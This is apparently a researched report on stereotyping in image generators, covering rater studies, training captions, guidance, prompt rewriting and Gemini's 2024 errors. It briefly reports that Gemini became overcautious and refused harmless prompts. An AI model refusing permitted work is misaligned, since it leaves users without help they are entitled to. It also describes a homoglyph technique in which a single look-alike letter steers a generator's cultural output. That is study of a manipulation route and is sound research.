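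Raters in *CulturalFrames* flagged between 10% and 16% of pictures as stereotypical, depending on the generator, with the highest rates for Japan and Iran. Better models weren't reliably less stereotypical. In six of the ten countries, the two commercial generators were rated more stereotypical than the two open ones. These rates look low beside Ghosh and colleagues' pictures of Egyptians flying in pharaonic headcloths, but the two studies measure different things. A third of the prompts in *CulturalFrames* concern festivals and other important dates, when traditional dress is often right. Each rater also saw one picture per prompt from each model, which the authors acknowledge makes repeated associations hard to spot. The study therefore probably underestimates cultural flattening.

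Comparisons between countries are also limited by weak agreement among raters, which was 0.32 for prompt matching on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters in Asian countries tended to give lower marks on several criteria, including image quality, so some of the gap between Japan and Germany may come from stricter marking. Imagen 3 also blocked 290 of the 983 prompts, mostly under its rules against depicting children, so the evidence about Google's model is incomplete.

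In their comments, raters from Japan and Iran mostly complained of absent rituals, wrong dress or the wrong local setting. Raters commenting on African scenes described the pictures as generic or Westernised, and Canadians noticed that Indigenous people were missing. Raters in Europe and South America often couldn't find anything in the picture that belonged to their country. The overall score raters gave a picture correlated only weakly with whether they saw a stereotype in it (−0.21), and much more strongly with whether it matched the prompt (0.68). A company that trains its generator on overall ratings would therefore learn little about stereotypes.

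*Culture in Action* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Flux and Qwen-Image on social activities such as eating and celebrating, and Gemini showed a similar imbalance between countries. Images of Global North countries were more faithful and less exaggerated than images of Global South countries. Recurring details in the images of Iranian celebrations included giant domes, traditional robes and "minarets in every scene". Those for Nepal were giant pagoda roofs, the Himalayas and traditional attire. Iranian birthday parties are more likely to take place in living rooms, and many Nepalis live in the country's southern lowlands.

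The opposite mistake is to change the face and leave everything else Western. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* reports that Stable Diffusion, asked for a nurse, drew a white woman in a spotless hospital. Asking for an "Indian" nurse changed her features but hardly changed the background. India has plenty of spotless hospitals, so this picture could pass as accurate. A Western setting becomes a fault when every modern scene has one and local detail appears only in scenes that are rural, religious or old.

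### Religion and scenes with two people

Most tests ask for a picture of one person, which reveals little about whom a generator would depict as unfriendly or incompetent. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used scenes with two people and a role assigned to neither. In one scene, a Christian and a Buddhist are neighbours, and one of them is unfriendly. The generator can depict either as the unfriendly one or leave it unclear. The authors call a picture biased if it gives the role to the person the stereotype predicts, and counter-biased if it gives the role to the other.

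Researchers ran 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, through six generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, both released in 2026. Each prompt produced a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. Across the four commercial models, 25.9% of the photos were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics.

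The paper concludes that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. Its figures support a weaker claim, because a photo can leave the question open more easily than a comic can. In English, GPT-Image-2's photos were 18% biased, 68% neutral and about 15% counter-biased, while its comics were 40% biased, 16% neutral and 43% counter-biased. Its comics therefore went against the stereotype slightly more often than with it. Nano Banana 2's English comics did lean towards the stereotype, with 45% biased and 36% counter-biased. The percentages also pool seven kinds of bias, including age, gender and disability, and only two concern race and nationality or religion.

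The two open models, Flux and Stable Diffusion XL, were neutral in 93.6% of cases. Park and colleagues say this is because the models often failed to draw the characters that the prompt described, so no one could tell which was which. A generator can therefore score well on a bias test just because it fails to follow the prompt.

Some stereotypes appeared in all three formats, regardless of which character had the unflattering role. A Jewish character wore a kippah, a Christian wore a cross, a Mormon wore a white shirt and tie, and a North Korean defector wore worn-out or military-looking clothes. A kippah is accurate for many Jewish men, and a picture that must distinguish a Jew from a Muslim needs some visible sign. But most of the world's Jews don't wear one every day, and using it gives viewers the impression that religion is always visible. The Muslim surgeon in a skullcap is a similar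 case, except that in a two-person scene there is a reason to mark the difference.

Some outputs contained a visible attempt at fairness, such as a final panel in which the unfriendly Christian makes up with the Buddhist, or a caption that explicitly denies the stereotype. Park and colleagues regard these attempts as superficial because the same pictures can still use the stereotyped clothes and expressions.

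The choice of judges matters for all such tests. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which compares stereotyped, neutral and counter-stereotyped versions of the same prompt, checked its ratings with twelve unpaid student volunteers from the researchers' own group. Each scored 300 pictures from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical). People outside a culture can recognise a well-known stereotype of it, but they are less likely to notice a wrong garment or an invented ritual.

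### Reading colonial photographs

Midjourney can also describe a picture that the user uploads. The descriptions are meant as prompts for new pictures, so a stereotype in a description can reappear in the new pictures. In July 2024, Alenichev and colleagues used this function on 100 photographs and postcards of human zoos, most of them from exhibitions in Europe and the United States between the 1880s and the 1930s. They counted harmful descriptions in 20 captions per photograph and then generated more captions for close reading.

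The captions also presented the people as strange, violent or primitive in 28.4% of cases and infantilised them in 26.8%. Captions described the adults in a 1905 photograph of Congolese captives in London as children, and the man who had brought them there as a caretaker or teacher. Another caption described a picture from the 1958 Brussels World's Fair, in which a white crowd feeds a Congolese girl behind a fence, as a scene of inclusivity.

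Midjourney's captions also mentioned objects that weren't in the photographs. It added pipes for Native Americans, coconuts and flower skirts for people it took for Hawaiians, and boomerangs for people it took for Aboriginal Australians. These are stock props like those in generated pictures, and here they can't have come from the prompt, because the only input was a photograph without them. Midjourney also described Kanak women from New Caledonia as African.

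The study's choice of photographs probably brought out Midjourney's worst captions. The researchers chose photographs that circulate widely online, to make it more likely that Midjourney had been trained on them. All of the photographs staged colonised people as savages, so we can't infer from the results how Midjourney would caption an ordinary family photograph from Congo. But Midjourney's filters rejected 34 of the 134 photographs the researchers tried, and the captions for those might have been worse.

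### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when GPT-4o image generation launched, compares the new model with DALL·E 3 on prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "a doctor" or "three construction workers". A table gives the share of people depicted in each of seven race categories.

| Category | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
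|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The white share of individuals fell by 23 points, while the Black share rose by 19. East Asians became rarer. Indians and Southeast Asians, who together make up about a quarter of humanity, account for 2% of the individuals GPT-4o draws. OpenAI says its figures don't imply a single correct balance, and Ferreira gives a good reason to agree. A technology conference in Nairobi attracts different people from one in Silicon Valley, so a prompt that names neither place has no correct mix. But differences between places wouldn't explain why a generator leaves out Southeast Asians for every prompt.

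OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and measured the variety in two ways. The simpler measure is the share of prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries, which rose from 52% to 85% for individuals. The other is Shannon entropy, scaled to run from 0 when everyone falls in one category to 1 when all the categories are equally common:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₇ ln p₇) / ln 7

where p₁ to p₇ are the shares of the seven categories, and a category with no people adds nothing. Suppose 19 of the 20 doctors were white and one was Black. Then H = −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) / ln 7 ≈ 0.10. This prompt would count as a success on the simpler measure, although the result is close to uniform. GPT-4o's average was 0.36 for individuals, against 0.13 for DALL·E 3, so its pictures were more varied but still a long way from even.

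Balestri's figure of 96.9% for a later OpenAI model seems to contradict this progress. But the prompts and classifiers differed, and Balestri used the developer interface on Microsoft's cloud, not ChatGPT. Running OpenAI's prompts through that interface would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in interface.

Neither test has a category for Indigenous people. If GPT-4o drew a Diné doctor, the classifier would have to label her Latino, East Asian or something else, and if GPT-4o never drew one, the numbers in the table would not change. The test therefore can't detect the erasure that Ghosh and Caliskan found in Australia. It also can't detect caricature, because its prompts don't specify a group, so a model that drew every Mexican in a sombrero could still get a perfect score by varying the ethnicity of its doctors.

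One of OpenAI's tests does use a prompt that names a group, but it rewards uniformity. The test is meant to catch models that add diversity where it doesn't belong, for example by changing the race of the American founding fathers. It measures how often the people shown match an expected appearance, which they did 97% of the time for GPT-4o and 92% for DALL·E 3. Another example prompt is "A stereotypical Indian person", for which OpenAI expects no variation at all. A stereotypical picture is a fair answer to that prompt, but a picture of a person from Nagaland would presumably count as an error, because a classifier might well label their features East or Southeast Asian.

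Neither OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, nor its card for Images 2.5 includes a demographic test. Their tests of rule-breaking pictures don't show what a user gets by asking for a Mexican family at breakfast.

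## Training pictures, captions and the language of the prompt

Developers train image generators on hundreds of millions of photographs that people posted online, each paired with the text beside it. A model learns what "Mexican" looks like from the pictures paired with that word, which is why it might draw a Mexican person eating breakfast in a sombrero.

Companies seldom publish their training data, so most measurements come from open datasets. The best known is LAION, a family of datasets that a German non-profit compiled from an archive of the public web. The makers of Stable Diffusion used it to train early versions of the model.

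### Whose photographs are online

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied three English-language collections, including LAION's. They took captions that mention one of 20 common things, such as a house, a kitchen or a wedding dress, and used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. A country's share closely followed the size of its economy (rank correlation 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and had little to do with its population.

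A country with more training images isn't necessarily shown in more varied ways. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the LAION collection, but its pictures are mostly of mountains, scenic views and bridges. The pictures of Mexico are more varied, though many show police or migrants.

These counts also don't show who took the pictures. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which web pictures of African countries often reflected Western perspectives instead of local ones. For Indigenous peoples, the problem is older than the web. Edward Curtis, who photographed Native Americans across the western United States in the early twentieth century, retouched a picture of two men in a Piegan lodge to remove the clock between them. Museums and libraries have since put many such photographs online, with careful captions that name the people shown. Indigenous people's own snapshots are more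 likely to stay on a phone, or to have a caption that doesn't name them, such as "Sunday lunch at Mum's".

### What captions mention

People who write captions tend to skip whatever they take for granted. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, which describes how OpenAI prepared the training text for DALL·E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues give the example of the sink in a kitchen, which hardly anyone mentions. Captions often leave out the place too. Basu and colleagues found that 83.0% of the LAION captions about kitchens named no place, compared with 19.8% of those about flags. Even if the collection contains plenty of Moroccan kitchens, most of them probably don't help a model learn what "Moroccan kitchen" means.

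Ethnicity probably works the same way. People caption a photo of a powwow dancer "Native American dancer" but a photo of a Native American accountant at her desk "our new accountant". The words "Native American" therefore often appear with pictures of regalia, although most Native Americans wear ordinary clothes most days.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find about 200 million people in LAION pictures and label each by apparent gender and one of seven racial or ethnic groups, or as unclear. White people made up about 28% of the total, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The researchers then had a model describe each person and looked for topics that came up with a group more often than chance would predict. These included ageing, pregnancy and flowers for white people; cricket, Bollywood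 and the contact sport kabaddi for South Asian men; and Islam and weapons for Middle Eastern men. Where the original captions contained crime-related words, Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict.

The ethnicity labeller may account for some of this pattern. Girrbach and colleagues trained it on pictures found by searching captions for country names and related terms, so it may recognise some South Asians by their kabaddi kit. None of its seven groups is Indigenous, so the audit can't show how often "Native American" appears beside regalia, and the accountant example remains a plausible guess.

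### How a word turns into a costume

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to a picture, give the model the noisy version and the caption, and have it predict the noise. They then adjust the model to reduce its error, and go through the whole collection this way many times. If pictures captioned "Native American" often contain feathers, a model that associates those words with feathers will make smaller errors on average. If a photograph of a Native American accountant is captioned only "accountant", it affects what the model associates with accountants, not with the words "Native American".

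A model that learned this perfectly would draw costumes as often as the captioned photographs show them. In practice most diffusion models use guidance, a setting that pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then moves along the difference between them:

guided prediction = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

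The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. The usual settings are higher: 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. In idealised form, guidance changes how likely each picture is as follows:

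p_w(picture | prompt) ∝ p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w

The last term is the probability that a given picture would have the prompt as its caption, so a picture that fits the caption unusually well becomes more likely with every increase in w. As an invented example of how quickly this happens, suppose a small collection holds 11,000 photographs of people.

| Invented numbers | Costume | Everyday clothes |
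|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Captioned "Native American" | 600 | 400 |
| Share with that caption | 20% | 5% |

Of the 1,000 photographs captioned "Native American", 60% show a costume, so at w = 1 the model draws a costume 60% of the time. The caption appears on 20% of photographs with a costume and 5% of those without, so each increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds of a costume by four. The odds rise from 600:400 to 2,400:400 (86%) at w = 2 and 9,600:400 (96%) at w = 3. This happens even though the model has learned the proportions in the photographs correctly. In a real collection costumes would be much rarer overall, so the multiplier would be larger.

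Real generators follow the formula only roughly, and the measured effects are smaller. Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scales. Higher guidance exaggerated men's majority in jobs that men dominate in the United States in 96.2% of cases, but it exaggerated women's majority in only 39.6% of cases. They attribute this to the unprompted prediction, which leans female, so moving away from it shifts the faces towards men.

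The same logic would explain much of the costume in these pictures. If the unprompted prediction resembles the model's default person, guidance pushes a picture of a Māori cook away from whatever the cook shares with everyone else. Kim and colleagues tested gender and, more briefly, race, so their figures don't measure this effect on costume.

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias amplification comes from the trained model or from the settings used to generate images. They trained small models on data with a known bias, such as handwritten digits of which 90% had a matching background colour. With low guidance and few steps to remove the noise, the same trained model produced the matching colour less often than it appeared in the data. With high guidance, it did so more often. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew between 94.9% and 98.7% of its lawyers as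 men, depending only on the number of steps. Measured rates of stereotyping therefore depend partly on the settings.

All of this evidence comes from diffusion models. Autoregressive generators can use guidance too, but OpenAI has published too little about its recent ones to show whether they use it.

### Captions written by a machine

OpenAI dealt with poor captions by having a model write new ones. Betker and colleagues trained the model to describe pictures, then trained it further on a small set of long descriptions that covered the background, colours and style, and ran it over the whole training set. One photograph of a bathtub had come from the web with a remark about a plumbing shop, and its new caption described pendant lights, a potted plant and a wooden accent wall. In trial runs, image models trained mostly on such captions matched detailed prompts much better than a model trained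 on the original text. OpenAI then trained DALL·E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones.

Machine captioning could weaken or strengthen stereotypes. A machine that describes everything will mention the gas stove behind an Indigenous cook, and the model can then learn to associate the two. But the machine works only from the pixels, so it can name a people only when something in the picture indicates who they are. A photograph that a clinic captioned "Diné dentist Dr Begay with a patient" becomes "a dentist in blue scrubs smiles at a patient", while the powwow dancer is still labelled Native American. If the machine dropped "Native American" from half of the 400 everyday photographs in the invented collection above and from none of the costumed ones, the costume share would rise from 60% to 75% before guidance had any effect.

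Betker and colleagues don't report a test of this. The sample captions that Girrbach and colleagues published, from a different captioning model, fit the pattern. The caption for a woman in a dark blazer mentions her long black hair but gives no origin, while the caption for a speaker in a white robe and headscarf describes the clothes as "traditional Middle Eastern attire". The samples are too few to show how common this is.

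Evidence is firmer that captioning models have biases of their own. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* summarises earlier work in which the quality and content of machine captions differed between racial groups, and in which captioning models worsened the biases in their training data. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) found that machine captions are also less varied than web text, which matters more as a collection grows. Betker and colleagues warned that hard-to-detect patterns in a captioner's output, such as punctuation, capital letters and caption length, would become biases of the image model, so they kept some original captions in the training data.

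### One letter from another alphabet

The language of the prompt matters as well as its meaning. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share of captions that name a place is 1.8% in English and 26.4% in Spanish. A Spanish word is therefore paired with different photographs from its English translation, and a model could reflect that difference even when the prompt doesn't mention a country.

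Changing a single letter in a prompt can change which culture the generated images depict. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, using homoglyphs, characters from different scripts that look alike. The Latin A and the Greek Α are nearly indistinguishable on screen, but a computer stores them as different characters. When the researchers gave DALL·E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek first letter, it drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. Replacing the "o" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Arabic or Indian look-alike changed the women's faces, clothes and jewellery to match the culture associated with the script.

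To measure the effect, they wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food, and ran each through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without a homoglyph, starting from the same random noise. They then used a version of CLIP to score how well each picture matched a prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". Homoglyphs from all five scripts tested raised the score. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, and the Korean one strongly affected people. The effect is weaker in long prompts, and a clear instruction such as "blonde hair" can suppress it.

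The researchers traced the effect to the text encoder, which places the letters of a script closer to words for the matching culture ("Athens" and "Hellenic" for Greek) than to words such as "Washington" and "Western". The gap was 1.81 standard deviations for Greek, 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for letters used in African languages. An encoder trained on text in about a hundred languages showed no significant gap for any of these sets of letters.

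The association also depends on the model. The letter ọ occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages. When the prompt contained it, DALL·E 2 drew Vietnamese-looking people and Stable Diffusion drew African-looking ones. Struppek and colleagues point out that users might welcome this, because they could steer a Western default towards their own culture by typing a letter of their own script. The images would show that culture as the web's captions present it.

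### Whole prompts in other languages

Millions of people write their prompts in a language other than English. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS* ("surface over semantics"), studied what happens when a prompt's language suggests one culture and its words name another. Native speakers translated prompts such as "A photo of a German person" from English into 13 other languages. The prompts covered 171 national and cultural identities, and seven openly released models drew a picture for each one, about 150,000 in all.

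Suppose the prompt asks for a German in Finnish. The researchers compared the resulting picture with the average picture of a German across all prompt languages, and with the average picture from all Finnish prompts, whoever they asked for:

score = cos(picture, average German) − cos(picture, average Finnish-prompt picture)

A negative score means that the language influenced the picture more than the meaning did. To check the score, three annotators from Germany, India and China chose the culture that each of 450 pictures seemed to show. The score agreed with their majority choice 74.0% of the time.

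Six of the seven models had a negative average. The exception was AltDiffusion, which was trained on several languages, and even it followed the language more than the meaning for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training had not covered. Each of the other six showed a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. That label was given to the lowest-scoring quarter of model and language pairs, so it shows where the effect is worst, but some pairs would have received it however good the models were.

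Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures from Finnish prompts, whatever nationality the prompts named. More than a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had features such as sand, bush or arid land. FLUX's pictures from Chinese prompts contained 61.9% of the items on an existing list of visual stereotypes about Chinese people. Its pictures from Finnish prompts contained none of the items on the Finnish list, but that list has only one entry, "sauna".

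In the two models whose internals the researchers examined, the influence of the prompt's language grew stronger in the later layers of the text encoder. They suggest that an encoder trained on little text in a language relies on what the language looks like. If so, the effect could be severe for Indigenous languages, which have far less text online than Finnish. The study included none, so it doesn't show whether asking for a doctor in Quechua would produce an Andean shawl, an unrelated picture, or just a doctor.

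### Would better data fix it?

The best evidence that training data affects what image generators draw concerns gender. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they compared the share of women in LAION pictures captioned with it to the share of women that early versions of Stable Diffusion drew for it. The share in LAION accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share drawn. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white. Nobody seems to have done the comparison for costume or setting.

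Other results suggest that a model's pictures can be less varied than its training data. Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.3 drew mostly old and dilapidated Indian cars, although it was trained on LAION, whose photographs of Indian cars show many kinds. Across all 20 things they studied, real photographs were on average 2.7 times as varied as generated ones. Part of that gap may arise because generated pictures are often close-ups, while real photographs show things in many surroundings.

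Removing a bias at one setting may not remove it at others. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion that earlier researchers had retrained to balance men and women at the usual guidance scale. At other scales, the share of women still varied by 19.3 points. They cut this to 9.4 points by changing only the guidance step. Struppek and colleagues removed nearly all of the homoglyph effect by briefly retraining the text encoder, without new pictures.

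The claim that models amplify bias in their training data is disputed. Roos and colleagues describe work by Preethi Seshadri and others, who compared the gender balance in Stable Diffusion's pictures and its training set. Much of the apparent amplification came from comparing short test prompts with longer, more detailed training captions, but some remained after they allowed for this.

"Fixing the data" could mean several things. More photographs of a people, including any that communities might supply, would help only if they showed something new and their captions identified who was in them. Thousands more photographs of fjords would not have made the generated pictures of Norway more varied. But captions that always gave a person's ethnicity would be odd to write and would label people who may not want it. Lowering the guidance needs no new data, but it makes the picture follow the rest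 of the prompt less closely.

Outsiders can't tell which repair a commercial generator needs. OpenAI said only that DALL·E 3's training pictures came from "publicly available and licensed sources", and Basu and colleagues don't know how far their findings extend to closed collections like that one. If such a generator drew 90% of Native Americans in feathers, the feathers might appear in 90% of its captioned photographs of Native Americans, or in 60% with guidance supplying the rest. Automatic rewriting might also have added the word "feathers" to the user's request, since *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that such rewriting adds stereotyped details.

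## Automatic rewriting of the user's prompt

A company that wants its image generator to show a wider range of people can retrain the model on better data or, much more cheaply, change the text that reaches the model. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI changed the text in July 2022, using a rule meant to make an earlier version of DALL·E show people who better reflected the world's population when a prompt left out race and gender. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI assigned this task to the language model that was already rewriting prompts. That model now varies the people in a picture, but it also specifies their clothes, the buildings and the weather, often from a small set of clichés.

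### Varying the people

The people generated in early trials were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the instructions ChatGPT followed when rewriting prompts. It also tried a second step, in which another model revised ChatGPT's rewritten prompt. The scores below combine several sub-tasks that check whether the rewriting did what OpenAI wanted, and are meaningful only relative to each other.

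| Second rewriting step | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (launched) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with extra training | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, only 3.2 points above the untuned one, because a second step would have made the system slower and more complex. The scores also don't show how much more varied the finished pictures became.

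OpenAI published examples of prompt rewriting that went wrong. In one, a scene of tiny potato kings also included a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled white woman. In another, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both his ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him. The second example matters more for pictures of cultures, because a rewriter that adds an ancestry for variety may change the place too.

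Some rewritten prompts put all the ethnic variety into one picture. When researchers sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family" in January 2025, the rewriter described an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. Families like this exist, but a user who asks for five pictures of families would probably rather see five different families.

The rule also depended on the wording of the request. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) describe tests of DALL·E 3 from March and April 2024. The rewriter turned "a group of rich people" into "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but added no mention of diversity to "rich people". Even with the longer request, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. "A successful person" produced 20 young white men in Western business dress. The rewritten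 prompts specified a city office and a suit but not ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model supplied those itself.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate images of people at the start of February 2024. Three weeks later, users were sharing its images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The Post reported that Gemini had responded to a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" with images of a Black man, an Asian man, a darker-skinned man and a Native American man in a traditional headdress, all in colonial-era clothes. Elon Musk and others accused Google of bias against white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

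The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably wants more than one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was wrong. Separately, the model had become too cautious and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan said that Google had not intended Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. NPR (2024) reported that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes and better testing before launches.

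Raghavan's post doesn't describe the mechanism. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributes the errors to the rewriting of users' prompts. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested to the Post that Google might be adding ethnic terms at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Google might also have generated extra pictures and shown those with darker-skinned people first.

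If Mitchell's first guess is right, the headdress on the Founding Father shows that rewriting prompts for diversity can include Indigenous peoples while still exoticizing them. The added word puts a Native American in a picture that would otherwise have none, but the person's appearance still comes from the image model, which draws feathers.

It is unclear how often Gemini made such mistakes. Shortly before the pause, a Post reporter asked it for an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer, a gay couple, a beautiful woman and a handsome man, and got white people each time. Some of the mocked pictures were less absurd than others. A Black pope is a real possibility, since observers considered several African cardinals contenders.

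Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the problem in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They collected 756 groups of people in historical events, 600 of them for questions about race, and used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to label who had taken part. They generated images of each group with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups", and used software to sort the faces into seven racial categories.

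Without a diversity phrase in the prompt, DALL·E 3 was right about the presence or absence of each racial category 64.9% of the time, and its pictures showed about 1.3 categories too many. Adding either of two diversity phrases lowered accuracy to about 56.5% and raised the surplus to 2.0 or 2.2 categories, depending on the phrase. The plain requests were probably rewritten for diversity too, because OpenAI's interface for developers rewrote prompts by default. Stable Diffusion has no rewriter, and its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%. The race results are more reliable than the gender results, in which one row for DALL·E 3 is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion. The seven racial categories, like those in OpenAI's own tests, don't include Indigenous people.

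Google let Gemini generate images of people again in August 2024, with a new model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying users got the feature first, in English, and Gemini would not draw children or photorealistic, identifiable individuals. The post mentions better tests and "clear product principles", but not what now determines whom Gemini shows. A later Google model still drew no Black or Asian people in Balestri's test. Google may have dropped the diversity rule or may apply one only in its own app.

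### What the rewriter adds when the prompt names a place

The most detailed study of rewriting is *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, which Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues published in September 2026. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short English descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, work, politics and religion. The researchers also translated each description into the language of a particular place and added the place's name, as in "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. They used 31 combinations of language and place, covering 15 languages. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. Including the English originals, the benchmark has 8,960 prompts.

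Urman and colleagues sent the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, to Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and to GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, where the small model gpt-5.4-nano rewrote them. They chose these three systems because each returned the rewritten prompt to developers. They had also planned to include xAI's generator, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt.

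Their first score, markedness, measures how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt away from the version with no place. A language model turns each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

markedness = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt without a place, rewritten prompt with a place)

Suppose the list for "a living room" is (1, 0), the American version is (4, 3) and the Finnish one is (3, 4). The American version's similarity to the first list is 4/5 = 0.8, so its markedness is 0.2. The Finnish version's similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so its markedness is 0.4. The scores show which places the rewriter treats as ordinary. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Helsinki should differ from one in Houston.

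The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland in Finnish had the highest, up to 0.47 in DALL·E 3, with the Middle Eastern and North African places close behind. The unmarked default therefore looks American, and a place's markedness doesn't depend simply on whether it is Western.

The second score, flattening, measures whether the rewriter uses the same few words for a place whatever the subject. Urman and colleagues took the words that each rewriting had added and removed place names and filler. They then gave a high rating to words that the rewriter often adds for one place and rarely for others. From these ratings they calculated two shares:

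prevalence = distinctive added words / all different added words

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words / all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

If the rewriter added 1,000 different words across the Swiss prompts and 180 of them were distinctive, prevalence would be 0.18. If "alps", "chalet" or another of the top ten words appeared in 238 of the 280 prompts, spread would be 0.85, and flattening would be (0.18 + 0.85) / 2 ≈ 0.52. The actual Swiss scores were above 0.48 in every system. The highest score overall was 0.55, for Finland in Swedish with GPT-Image-1.5. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

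The table lists the five most distinctive words for seven places, in order.

| Place and language | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
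| Australia, English | kangaroo, outback, eucalyptus, opus, aboriginal | eucalyptus, outback, native, gum, opus | opus, eucalyptus, harbour, kangaroo, outback |
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet | alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley |
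| UK, English | decker, double, jack, telephone, victorian | jack, union, decker, double, telephone | decker, victorian, jack, telephone, cab |
| US, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

A galabeya is a long robe, a felucca is a sailing boat, and papel picado is Mexican cut-paper bunting. "Opus" almost certainly refers to the Sydney Opera House, because software had changed "opera" to "opus" as if it were a plural.

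Rewriting turned the prompt "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a jogger beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background, and added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an Australian opposition politician. This can happen without anyone believing the stereotype, because a rewriter that has to add detail to a very short prompt, with only a country's name to go on, will add what is most typical of that country.

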